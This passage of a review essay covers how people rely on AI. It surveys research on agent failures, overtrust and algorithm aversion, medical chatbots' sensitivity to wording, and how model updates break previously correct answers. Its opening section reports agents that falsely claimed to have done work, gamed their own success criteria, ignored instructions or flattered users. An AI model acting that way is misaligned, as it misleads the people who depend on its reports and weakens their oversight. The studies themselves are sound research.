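More recent workplace evidence concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and identified 4,367 that described an agent failing the person who had delegated the work. They excluded cases where the agent couldn't do the task, so the study covers conduct such as ignoring instructions, running without progress or reporting work that the agent hadn't done.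 About 10% of the failures were such false reports. One user later discovered that an agent hadn't really updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so.

An agent's user often reads a report instead of watching the work, so a failure can stay hidden even if it would have been obvious in the output. In a follow-up survey, Mittal and colleagues gave 73 experienced users written examples of 23 kinds of failure, five kinds to each person. Users expected the failures they rated most serious to be the hardest to notice. Users who had never met a given kind of failure rated it harder to notice than users who had. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and they were judging descriptions, so the survey doesn't measure how many failures people miss. Only four of 17 users reported meeting an agent that gamed its own success criteria, but users can't report failures they never noticed, so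 such behaviour may be rare or may usually go undetected.

The survey also suggests that people build their mental models from a poor sample of past failures. When Mittal and colleagues first asked participants to recall a failure, only about half described a specific one. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology unprompted, but 81% of the people who later read about it found it familiar. How often people recalled a kind of failure did not correlate with how many had experienced it.

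Workers can also misjudge the quality of the work they produce with AI, which is a different mistake from misjudging the AI itself. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Daniela Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues (2026) had 246 people use ChatGPT to answer 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their own results less accurately.

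Participants rarely sent ChatGPT more than one prompt per problem, so few of them would have seen it contradict itself. But if someone overestimates the score they achieved with ChatGPT, that doesn't prove they overestimate ChatGPT itself. They could know exactly how often it fails on such problems and wrongly believe they had caught most of the failures. Better information about the model would do little for that person, because they need to know how many errors they missed.

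### When people give up on the AI

Research on simpler algorithms shows the opposite reaction. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people choose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. This underreliance resembles the reaction of the parents who turned down a useful chatbot after seeing it make strange mistakes.

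People could easily see those forecasters' errors and turn to a human instead. Jones and colleagues tested what happens when errors are just as plain but the only alternative is people's own uncertain judgment. In the version with feedback, participants talked with an AI adviser about four questions they had felt sure about, then one they had felt unsure about. One adviser was right in half of the first four conversations. When it disagreed with participants, it persuaded them 77% of the time in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth, so they were learning to resist it. On the final question, which they had felt unsure about, it persuaded 80%.

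An adviser that had been wrong all four times still persuaded 61% of participants on the final question, while the researchers expected about 40% to change their answers by chance. The half-right adviser persuaded more people, which is the closest thing to direct evidence that people accept more answers from an adviser with a mixed record than from one with a bad record, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the half-right adviser's final answer was wrong, it persuaded 71% of participants, though only 21 people received that wrong answer.

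These advisers had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, so ordinary wrong answers may convince fewer people. But participants in another of the team's experiments showed no general aversion to AI, following AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Overreliance also doesn't require uneven performance, because without feedback people often believed even an adviser that was always wrong.

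Uneven performance leads to overreliance when the user sees one plausible answer, can't judge it and never learns how it turned out. Successes on requests the user can check then make the answers they can't check seem more credible. Uneven performance leads to underreliance when the failure is obvious and the user has another way to do the job, especially if a different wording would have worked and they don't try it. The same person can do both. Someone might stop using an AI for spreadsheet formulas because the first one returned an error, but keep trusting its explanations of tenancy law.

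## What happens when people describe medical problems in their own words?

Medical research has come closest to tracing how the wording of a request to AI affects a person's decision, although no single study covers every step. Many people consult AI before making such decisions. In a survey cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026), 41% of people who had used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

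*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested two general models (GPT-3.5 and Llama 3) and three specialized in medical text (BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT) on multiple-choice medical exam questions from MedMCQA, a large dataset. It used 100 questions for each of three conditions: the original wording, synonyms for the medical terms (such as "pyrexia" for "fever"), and restructured sentences. In one example, a model given the original wording correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in a 72-year-old smoker with a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest, but it chose fluid in the lungs when the sentences were restructured.

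The models' "response rate" was 98–99% with the original wording, about 96% with synonyms and 93–95% with restructured sentences. Alkaeed defines this rate as the share of valid responses but later treats it as accuracy, though a valid response can be wrong. An accuracy of 99% would also be surprising for GPT-3.5, and even more so for ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, which aren't designed to write answers.

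Some of the rewordings also changed the meaning. Alkaeed's example of a synonym for "auscultation" is "stethoscope", but auscultation means listening to sounds inside the body, and a stethoscope is the instrument a doctor uses to do it. So the study suggests that rewording has a small effect on some old models, but it can't show how often a true paraphrase changes a diagnosis.

### Typing errors and colourful language

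Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, used text closer to what patients write. They took 61 questions from cancer patients, with case summaries by GPT-4, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They altered each message in nine ways, such as adding typing errors, adding extra spaces or switching the patient's gender. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med then answered every version. The smaller Llama model labeled each reply by whether it advised the patient to manage at home, to visit a clinic, or to have a lab test or something similar.

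To allow for variation between reruns, the team subtracted the changes that came from rerunning the original message. This is what remained for advice on managing at home, in percentage points:

| Alteration | Advice changed | Changed to home care | Wrongly changed to home care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
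| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Average of all nine | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

The last column covers only messages with a clinician's verdict, so its values can exceed those in the column before it. On average, altered messages led models to wrongly recommend home care about 41 more times in 1,000 than reruns did. Advice on visiting a clinic changed less, by 2.8 points on average. As with the pathology slides, overall accuracy did not change, presumably because other replies improved.

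The two largest effects came from colourful and uncertain language, the alterations most likely to change the medical meaning. A companion study, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), used instructions to include words like "really" and "very" for colourful language, and "possibly" and "maybe" for uncertain language. A doctor might reasonably respond differently to "my chest hurts", "my chest really hurts" and "maybe my chest hurts". Changes to spacing and capital letters carry no medical information, and typing errors rarely do. These three kinds of change altered the advice on home care by 5 to 7 points, which is the better estimate of the effect of wording alone.

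The companion study also gave altered cases to 36 medical students and found that their decisions were steadier than the models' when gender or style changed. The study measured steadiness by how well a decision on the original case predicted the decision on the altered one. A model that sent every patient to a clinic would score zero on this measure, even though rewording would never change its advice. The models in this study almost always advised against home care and in favour of tests, so the comparison may make them look less steady than they were.

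Gourabathina and colleagues separately tested diagnosis on 1,333 exam and dermatology cases. Seven alterations to the text, including typing errors and lower case, reduced accuracy by about 7% on average. They conclude that the problem is worse in conversation, but their results don't support this, since accuracy fell by 7.5% when the models read the case as written and by 7.6% in a conversation with several turns.

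### What the patient doesn't mention

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a patient who types "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning." Correcting the spelling would produce a paraphrase, and the best reply would stay the same. But the patient hasn't mentioned that they have diabetes, have skipped an insulin injection and are breathing strangely. These facts suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that needs emergency care. A message that included them wouldn't be a paraphrase of the first, and a model should answer it differently.

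*How User Framing Affects Medical AI Reliability*, an article on HealthManagement.org, describes tests in which leaving out clinical information lowered every model's accuracy. Accuracy fell most without the results of physical examinations and laboratory tests, which people typing at home often don't have.

The medical students in the companion study were also affected by how a case was presented, recommending more home care and fewer tests when they read it as an AI-generated conversation or summary. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues point out that these formats may hide or play down clinical facts, so the students may have been responding to missing information rather than to style.

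### The Oxford trial

In a randomized trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios and asked them to identify the likely condition and choose what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes the doctor-written scenarios. In one, a young man gets a severe headache after a night out, and in another, a new mother is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Some participants used a language model, while a control group used other sources, such as online searches or their own judgment.

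When the models worked alone, they identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and they made no better decisions than the control group.

According to the Oxford account, participants often didn't know what to tell the model, the model could give very different answers to slightly different questions, and its replies often mixed good advice with bad. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes replied with misleading or incorrect information.

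Only the second difficulty is about wording, and the trial can't show how much of the gap wording explains, because participants chose both which facts to mention and how to phrase them. The gap is at least 60 points, and typing errors and similar changes reduced accuracy in the diagnosis test by about 7%. If that loss carried over in full, it would explain roughly 7 of the 60 points. This comparison is rough because the models and cases differed, and the true share could be considerably larger because people's own phrasing varies more than spacing and capital letters do.

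A follow-up experiment could separate the causes by having doctors rewrite each participant's messages twice, first in clear language without adding any facts, then with the missing facts included. The improvement from the first rewrite would measure the effect of wording, and the further improvement from the second would measure the effect of omissions. Any remaining gap would have to come from later in the conversation, for instance from a user who saw the right condition in a list and chose another.

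The participants were also acting out symptoms they didn't have. Real patients might notice more, or be too ill or frightened to explain themselves well. The models are also no longer new, since *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) already discussed results like these in October 2025.

### Believing a poor answer

Bad advice caused by a change of wording does harm only if somebody follows it. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) examines how people judge AI medical advice. The 2024 preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, describes three experiments with about 100 people each. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four doctors rated the AI answers, which the team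 then divided into high and low accuracy.

In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time. In the second, they didn't know the source and judged the answers themselves:

| | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
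| Would follow the advice, out of 5 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The accurate AI answers, but not the less accurate ones, scored significantly higher than the doctors' on validity and trust. None of the differences in willingness to follow the advice were statistically significant. In the third experiment, participants saw answers labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI assistance. The "doctor" label increased trust in the accurate AI answers but not in the less accurate ones.

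Some of the AI answers counted as less accurate may have been mostly right, because an answer fell into that group if three of the four doctors rated its accuracy "maybe" and the fourth "yes". The 87% is therefore not the share of wrong answers that people accepted. Participants also found the doctors' answers harder to understand, which may have made people trust them less. The safest conclusion is that people struggled to tell the better AI answers from the worse ones.

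Combining this with the earlier results gives a rough estimate of how many people could be misled. If altering a message adds 41 wrong recommendations of home care per 1,000, and people consider 87% of poor answers valid, then about 36 more people in 1,000 would believe advice to stay at home when they need care. This assumes that people judge triage advice from a later model the way they judged GPT-3's short answers. It also doesn't show how many of the 36 would stay at home or become more ill as a result. Participants in the *NEJM AI* study read other people's questions and had no symptoms of their own to make them doubt the reply.

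### When the model asks questions

Newer systems still make serious mistakes when judging how urgent a case is. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They gave it 60 cases under 16 conditions each, and it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. In borderline cases, the odds of a shift in its advice were about 12 times as high when friends or relatives played down the symptoms, though the margin of error is wide, from about 4 to 37 times. Most of these shifts were towards less urgent care. A relative's opinion is also weak evidence about the patient's condition, so this result doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

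Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that this test resembled an exam, because the system had to pick one of four options and couldn't ask clarifying questions. They tested five leading models, including GPT-5.2, and blame the format for the failures. This is reassuring only if models ask the right questions when allowed to.

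In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested three models similar to those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They wrote four cases that opened with a short, vague message and ran each case once per model. In 9 of the 12 runs, the first reply gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. Most first replies also included questions, but in a case about vomiting, none of the models' replies included questions about chronic illness or regular medication. When the opening message was "chest hurt", all three replies began with warning signs and included questions. The replies were therefore less cautious when the description sounded harmless, which is also when patients are least likely to suspect anything serious.

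The researchers then added a general instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice. None of the 12 first replies now started with home care, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication at the start. This shows that a model can ask more questions and still miss the most important one, though four hand-picked cases can't show how often that happens.

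Patients also have to notice when a chatbot is asking them something. In interviews by Sayres and colleagues at Google, all ten people answered when a chatbot asked only questions for several turns. In the next round, another chatbot mixed its questions into long answers, and only one person in ten answered them directly. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider".

The team then built a chatbot that put its questions in the main column and its best answer so far in a separate one. In a randomized comparison, 130 people discussed their own health questions with this chatbot and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The new chatbot's first reply asked a specific clarifying question in 88% of the conversations that people shared, compared with 8% for Gemini. People found the new chatbot more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which one to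 use next time. The study didn't check whether people made better decisions, and the chatbots differed in layout as well as in how many questions they asked.

A different approach is to have the AI take its questions from medical flowcharts. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) tested a system that uses 100 charts from the American Medical Association and found that it followed them correctly 99.1% of the time across many conversational styles. This is encouraging evidence that the system can handle harmless changes in wording, but the patients were simulated. The system also has to find the right chart first, and that chart was among its top three choices in 95.3% of tests.

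The best evidence from real patients comes from *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). At a clinic in Boston, 100 adults chatted with AMIE, a Google system, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE based its questions on the possible diagnoses and the information still missing. It then summarized the patient's account so that the patient could correct it. Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possibilities in 90% of cases and in its top three in 75%.

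These figures suggest that a system can get much of the information it needs from people who describe their own symptoms. But they aren't comparable to the 34.5% from the Oxford trial, which measured what users concluded rather than what the AI listed. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, a doctor watched every chat, and all the patients had an appointment with a clinician. The study had no group using a chatbot that asked fewer questions, so it can't show how much the questions helped. Testing that would mean repeating the Oxford trial with both kinds of chatbot and comparing what people decide to do.

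## Can a more accurate update make people and AI do worse together?

What people learn from an AI's past answers applies to the version that gave them. If the developer replaces that version, the new one may be more accurate overall but fail in cases where users had learned to trust the old one. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories, and found that such an update can make a person and an AI do worse together than before.

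*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter version of the work, gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will soon be back in hospital, so they can join a costly support programme. The AI is right 95% of the time, and over a year the doctor learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may make the wrong decision for some of them.

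These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper. Out of 1,000 patients, the old version is wrong about 50, and the doctor has learned to override it for exactly those patients. The new version is wrong about 20, but they are all elderly patients, and she accepts its predictions for them.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI | 50 | 20 |
| Errors the doctor corrects | 50 | 0 |
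| Errors in the final decisions | 0 | 20 |

The new version is right about the 50 patients the old one got wrong, but the doctor still overrides it in those cases, so the improvement doesn't even save her work. The update does harm only because this doctor knew the old version so well. A doctor who accepted every prediction would have gone from 50 wrong decisions to 20.

### What a high score can hide

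Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the user trusts the AI and the old version was right. An update is globally compatible if the new version is right in every case where the old one was, whatever any particular user believes. Few updates are likely to meet the global standard in full, so they also define a compatibility score. Let A(x, h) be 1 if version h recommends the right action in case x and 0 if it doesn't. For an old version h₁ and a new version h₂, the score is

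C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁) · A(x, h₂) / Σ A(x, h₁).

This is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. In the hospital example it is 930/950, or about 0.98.

That is the lowest score the new version could get, because it makes only 20 errors in total, so at most 20 of the 950 cases can have gone from right to wrong. When both versions are very accurate, the score is bound to be high, so the number of new errors (often called negative flips) is more informative.

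The score also doesn't depend on what users do. If the 20 new errors had been for patients whose predictions the doctor always checks, the score would still be 0.98, but the final decisions could all have been right.

The formula can be applied to prompts as well as patients. It gives a score of 64/80, or 0.80, for replacing the hypothetical Model A, which fails on whole tasks, with Model B, which fails on particular wordings. A user who had correctly learned from Model A that rewording makes no difference would be wrong about Model B.

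### Working with Marvin

To study updates with real people, Bansal and colleagues built an online game in which paid workers labelled box-like objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI named Marvin. The correct labels were random, so nobody could become good at the task. Workers could only learn to recognise when Marvin was likely to be wrong, because its errors followed a simple rule, such as being wrong about blue squares.

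In each of 150 rounds, a worker saw an object and Marvin's recommendation, then either accepted it or chose "compute", which always gave the right label but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned $0.04, and accepting a wrong one cost $0.16. Marvin began with an accuracy of 80%, so a worker who accepted everything would earn, on average,

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per round.

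Always choosing "compute" also earned nothing, so the only way to make money was to learn where Marvin failed.

At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group of workers, the rule for which objects Marvin got wrong stayed the same. A second group got a compatible update that narrowed the rule, for instance from blue squares to small blue squares. A third group got an incompatible update, with a new rule that included objects Marvin used to get right.

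Compatible updates improved the workers' results, but workers with the incompatible update did worse than they would have if Marvin had stayed at 80% accuracy. They had to learn the new rule from the result of each round, and their performance dropped before it settled again.

The payments help explain why. A worker who always knew when Marvin was wrong would earn 3.2 cents per round before the update and 3.4 cents after. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the update could therefore add at most 15 cents to that worker's earnings, while accepting a single wrong recommendation cost 16 cents. Workers could also lose money by choosing "compute" for objects that Marvin now got right.

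Bansal and colleagues set the penalty high to imitate high-stakes decisions, but the high penalty also made it easy for an update to do harm. With a penalty of 4 cents, the same worker could have made three such mistakes and still come out ahead. Even at the original penalty, if the game had continued for 750 rounds after the update, the possible gain would have been $1.50, enough to cover nine mistakes.

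Outside the game, relearning might take much longer. Marvin made about 11 errors in the last 75 rounds, and workers saw the outcome immediately. The doctor would see one new error in every 50 patients and might not find out about it for weeks. Users of a more accurate update have fewer chances to discover its remaining errors.

### Penalizing new errors

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. They trained one classifier on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000, then repeated this 500 times for each of three predictions. The replacements were always better on average at ranking cases by risk, but their compatibility scores were low:

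| Prediction | Logistic regression | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| A convict will reoffend | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| A borrower will fail to repay | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| A patient will die in hospital | 0.40 | 0.76 |

The score of 0.40 means that the new classifier got wrong 60% of the cases the old one got right. Two accurate classifiers can't produce a score that low. If the old one was right in a share *a* of all cases, the new one must be wrong in at least 0.6*a* of them, so it can be right more often than the old one only if *a* is below about 62%. Either the old classifier was poor, or the new one was right less often despite ranking cases better. The score shows the risk of replacing a weak model trained on very little data, but it is less informative about an update from 95% to 98% accuracy.

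Their remedy is a change to the training objective. A classifier learns by reducing a loss, L, which for each example is −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct answer. Ordinary loss ignores what the previous version did. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty that applies only if the old version was right:

new loss = L + λL if the old version was right, and L if it was wrong.

With λ = 1, a mistake on a case the old version got right counts double, and with λ = 4 it counts five times. A larger λ makes new errors rarer, but it also puts less relative weight on correcting the old ones. For logistic regression, compatibility could rise a fair amount with little loss of performance, but further increases reduced performance more sharply. Training the new classifier to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well, partly because it copied the old one's mistakes.

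This penalty covers every case the old version got right, including cases that a particular user never sees or never trusted the AI to handle. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) looks for a better trade-off by adapting the update to the individual user.

### Do chatbot users have a rule to unlearn?

The workers could learn that Marvin failed on blue squares, but chatbots' failures rarely follow such a simple rule. *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, another 2019 paper by the same team, found that people's mental models of an AI depend on how simple its pattern of errors is, how random that pattern is, and how many features the task has. Errors that depend on wording seem hard to learn in all three respects, because no simple property of a prompt reliably predicts failure, the same prompt can give different results, and people can phrase a request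 in countless ways.

An incompatible update may therefore harm chatbot users less than it harmed Marvin's partners. Users who never knew which answers to reject are like the doctor who accepts everything, and they benefit from any rise in accuracy as long as they keep asking similar questions.

People can learn some patterns in language systems' errors, though. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), participants had to decide when a translation was bad enough to make a question-answering system fail, and so worth redoing. Their choices gradually improved as they worked through the questions.

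Users may also learn something narrower, such as a way of asking that usually works. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users in 2023 and 2024. They separated the phrasing of requests from their content and found that phrasing settled into a pattern within three to five sessions. An update that fails on a user's habitual phrasing could affect much of what that person does with the AI.

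But people can change how they phrase requests when the model changes. Zhu and colleagues followed 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They phrased their requests similarly across their last few GPT-3.5 sessions, but their first GPT-4 sessions differed from these about as much as a new user's early attempts differ from one another. These people had chosen to try GPT-4 and knew they were using it, so they may have been experimenting. People who don't know about an update don't have that reason to experiment. The study also didn't measure whether the participants got better answers.

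People can adapt to a better model even without knowing which one they have. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024), 1,893 people tried to reproduce a picture in at least ten attempts, using a randomly assigned image generator. Those with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than those with the older DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3 produced only 51% of this improvement. The other 49% came from people adjusting their prompts to the better generator.

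The old prompts worked better on the new model on average, and people quickly found ways to improve them. This is the most encouraging evidence about updates, but the conditions were favourable because participants could compare every result with the target and had not first grown used to the other generator. A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge, which removed 58% of the improvement.

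A better model can also appear worse because people ask more of it, like the calculus model in Vafa and colleagues' example. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which 100 users of each of two models ask for a routine email, and both models write a usable one 90% of the time. The better model's emails are more often excellent, which encourages its users to request a difficult email next. In the second round, it receives 10 routine and 80 difficult requests and succeeds on 65 of the 90. The other model receives 80 routine and 10 difficult requests and succeeds on 75, even though it is no better at either kind.

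Li's example shows how a live trial could favour the weaker model. It doesn't show that the better model's users are worse off, because they get 56 usable difficult emails and the weaker model's users get three. Li also describes the opposite problem, in which an improvement goes unnoticed because users have learned to avoid the requests it affects, much as the doctor keeps overriding correct predictions.

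### Silent updates and announced ones

Nobody seems to have repeated the Marvin experiment with a chatbot, and later experiments on updates test different parts of the problem. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) studied whether people notice a change. In each of eight rounds, 252 participants looked for matches to American Civil War portraits using a face recognition model from either 2017 or 2021, chosen at random. The older model returned 378 results on average and the newer one 20. Even so, participants said the model had changed 57% of the time when it had, and 62% of the time when it hadn't.

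The newer model did no detectable harm. Participants found 63% of the true matches among its results, compared with 56% for the older model, and were equally precise with both. Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement minimal, but their measure leaves out matches that a model never returned. The newer model returned 76% of the true matches and the older one 54%. Multiplying the two percentages for each model suggests a large improvement in the share of all true matches that people and model found together, from roughly 30% to 48%.

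This doesn't contradict the game's results, because the model could change every round and participants had little chance to learn one version's errors. In a follow-up, ten regular users of a photo identification website could switch between the two models and knew that one was new. They preferred the new one for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and both for 19. Even though they knew about the update, they formed conflicting theories about what each model was good at.

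In Wang and Yin's *Watch Out for Updates* (2023), participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default, with recommendations from an AI. The study then announced an update that changed only which features the AI highlighted as reasons for its recommendations. People noticed the change, but the study found no reliable change in how often they followed the AI. On the loan task, where they had some prior knowledge, their stated trust shifted according to how well the new reasons fitted their existing beliefs. They never learned whether the AI was right, so they had little else to judge the update by.

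Announcing an update can raise trust by itself. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024), 300 people worked with a simulated AI that identified animals or shapes, some familiar and some obscure. Its accuracy was 80% in the first ten rounds, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. Before the last ten, some participants read that the AI had an updated model, while others read an apology, a denial, a promise to do better or no message.

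The AI was equally accurate for every group, but people who read about an update ended up trusting it more than they had at the start. Their trust was about 0.7 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than among people who read nothing. The message arrived just as the AI improved, so the experiment can't show how long trust would last after an update that made the AI worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier work in which users often kept their trust even when an update reduced performance.

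A notice that mentioned only the rise from 95% to 98% could therefore lead the doctor to check even fewer predictions for elderly patients. To prevent the 20 wrong decisions, the notice would have to mention that the new version's errors are in the predictions for those patients.

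## How often do language model updates break what worked, and whom does that harm?

Researchers count negative flips, the answers that an update turns from right to wrong, by giving both versions the same questions, but they don't all divide by the same number. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the questions the old version got right, so their negative flip rate is one minus the compatibility score. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, divide by all the questions:

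negative flip rate = (questions the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all questions).

The choice of denominator hardly matters for the doctor's AI, because 20 new errors are 2.1% of 950 correct predictions and 2.0% of 1,000 patients. It matters a lot for a model that was often wrong before the update.

A change in average accuracy doesn't reveal either rate, because it is a difference between two numbers:

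change in accuracy = share newly right − share newly wrong.

Sheng and Lu tested five updates of open models. In one, Alibaba replaced Qwen2 with Qwen2.5 after three months. The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter versions of both did on exam questions (MMLU-Pro), school maths (GSM8K) and short programs (HumanEval).

| | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3,000 | 1,319 | 164 |
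| Right before the update | 999 | 1,075 | 115 |
| Newly right | 520 | 166 | 22 |
| Newly wrong | 274 | 45 | 12 |
| Right after the update | 1,245 | 1,196 | 125 |
| Flips as a share of earlier right answers | 27.4% | 4.2% | 10.4% |

Accuracy on the exam questions rose by 8.2 points, but the new version missed more than a quarter of the questions the old one had answered correctly. That share overstates how much the update broke. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, and the models had to choose one without working through the problem, so some of the old version's right answers must have been lucky guesses. If each version knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, about 175 of the 274 answers that went from right to wrong would be lucky guesses that the new version didn't repeat.

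Guesses are rarely right on the maths problems, so the 4.2% is a better measure of lost ability. Some of those flips may still be noise. Rerunning another small Qwen model on identical GSM8K prompts changed 2.2% of its outcomes. If half of those changes were for the worse, a similar amount of noise would explain perhaps 15 of the 45 flips.

Across all five updates and six tests, the share of previously correct answers that became wrong ranged from 2.6% to 55.2%. The highest share came from a Mistral model that had solved only 449 problems on a harder maths test before the update and failed 248 of them afterwards.

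These rates matter most to people who, like the doctor, know the old version well. Average accuracy describes the experience of someone who sends a random selection of questions, and for that person Qwen2.5 was a clear improvement on school maths, from 81.5% to 90.7%. Few real users know exactly which problems Qwen2 can solve, but someone who did, and sent only those, would see their success rate fall from 100% to 95.8%. They would also miss the 166 newly solved problems, because they had stopped asking about them.

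### One update, several prompts

Whether an update helps can depend on the wording of the request. Ma, Yang and Kästner showed this in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2024) with five versions of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released between March 2022 and September 2023. Each version labeled online comments as toxic or non-toxic with each of four prompts: a short instruction, the same instruction placed after the comment, a detailed instruction, and a short instruction with two examples.

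Every pairing of an older model version with a newer one counted as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update, and in most of those it fell by more than 5 points. In 55% of the updates, some prompts got better while others got worse. One of these updates happened without notice for developers who used the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo". On one set of comments, it lowered accuracy by 9.6 points for the short instruction and raised it by about 4 points for the prompt with examples. The detailed instruction was the best prompt for that set in every version except the last, where the prompt with examples was 8.7 points more accurate.

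In 87.9% of the updates that raised accuracy, at least one correct label also became wrong, though one such change is likely in a set of up to 1,000 comments. The share of all individual predictions that went from right to wrong, 10.9%, is more useful. In 63.8% of these cases, the model had given the same label in all 20 repeated runs, so rerunning the prompt would have given no warning.

Accuracy can mislead here because 959 of the 1,000 comments in one set were non-toxic. A program that called everything non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, more than any combination of model and prompt in the study. The update from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy on that set by 11.8 points on average and lowered it by 16.8 on a set of GitHub discussions, 43% of which were toxic. A version that calls fewer things toxic would produce both results. Consistent with this, 90% of all regressions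 in the GitHub set were on toxic discussions. The updates may therefore have changed the models' threshold for calling something toxic more than they damaged the models' understanding, but a moderator who relied on the old threshold would still have missed abuse.

Something similar happened with much newer models. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (October 2026) gave successive models the same fixed prompts and had them grade from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage was to a search query. With a single direct prompt, GPT-4o Mini gave the same grade as human assessors 55.8% of the time on one collection and 60.3% on another. Its successor, GPT-5 Mini, did so 35.6% and 38.7% of the time.

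Yu and colleagues report a regression rate of 28.0% for this update and describe it as a share of the older model's correct judgments. Their accuracy figures imply that it is a share of all judgments, because accuracy fell by over 20 points, more than losing 28% of the correct judgments could cause. The update lost close to half of the correct judgments. The update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash had a regression rate of only 2.3%, or about 5% of the correct judgments.

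GPT-5 Mini was only somewhat worse at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones. Its grades' correlation with the human grades fell from 0.61 to 0.56 on the first collection and hardly at all on the second, so much of the drop in agreement probably came from using the scale differently. A search company that keeps only passages graded 2 or higher could get very different results after this update, while one that sorts passages by grade might notice little. When the researchers had the models grade each passage against a list of questions instead, GPT-5 Mini matched the human grades more often than GPT-4o Mini. A developer who tested only one of the two prompts and assumed the result held for the other would have been wrong.

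### What nobody wrote in the prompt

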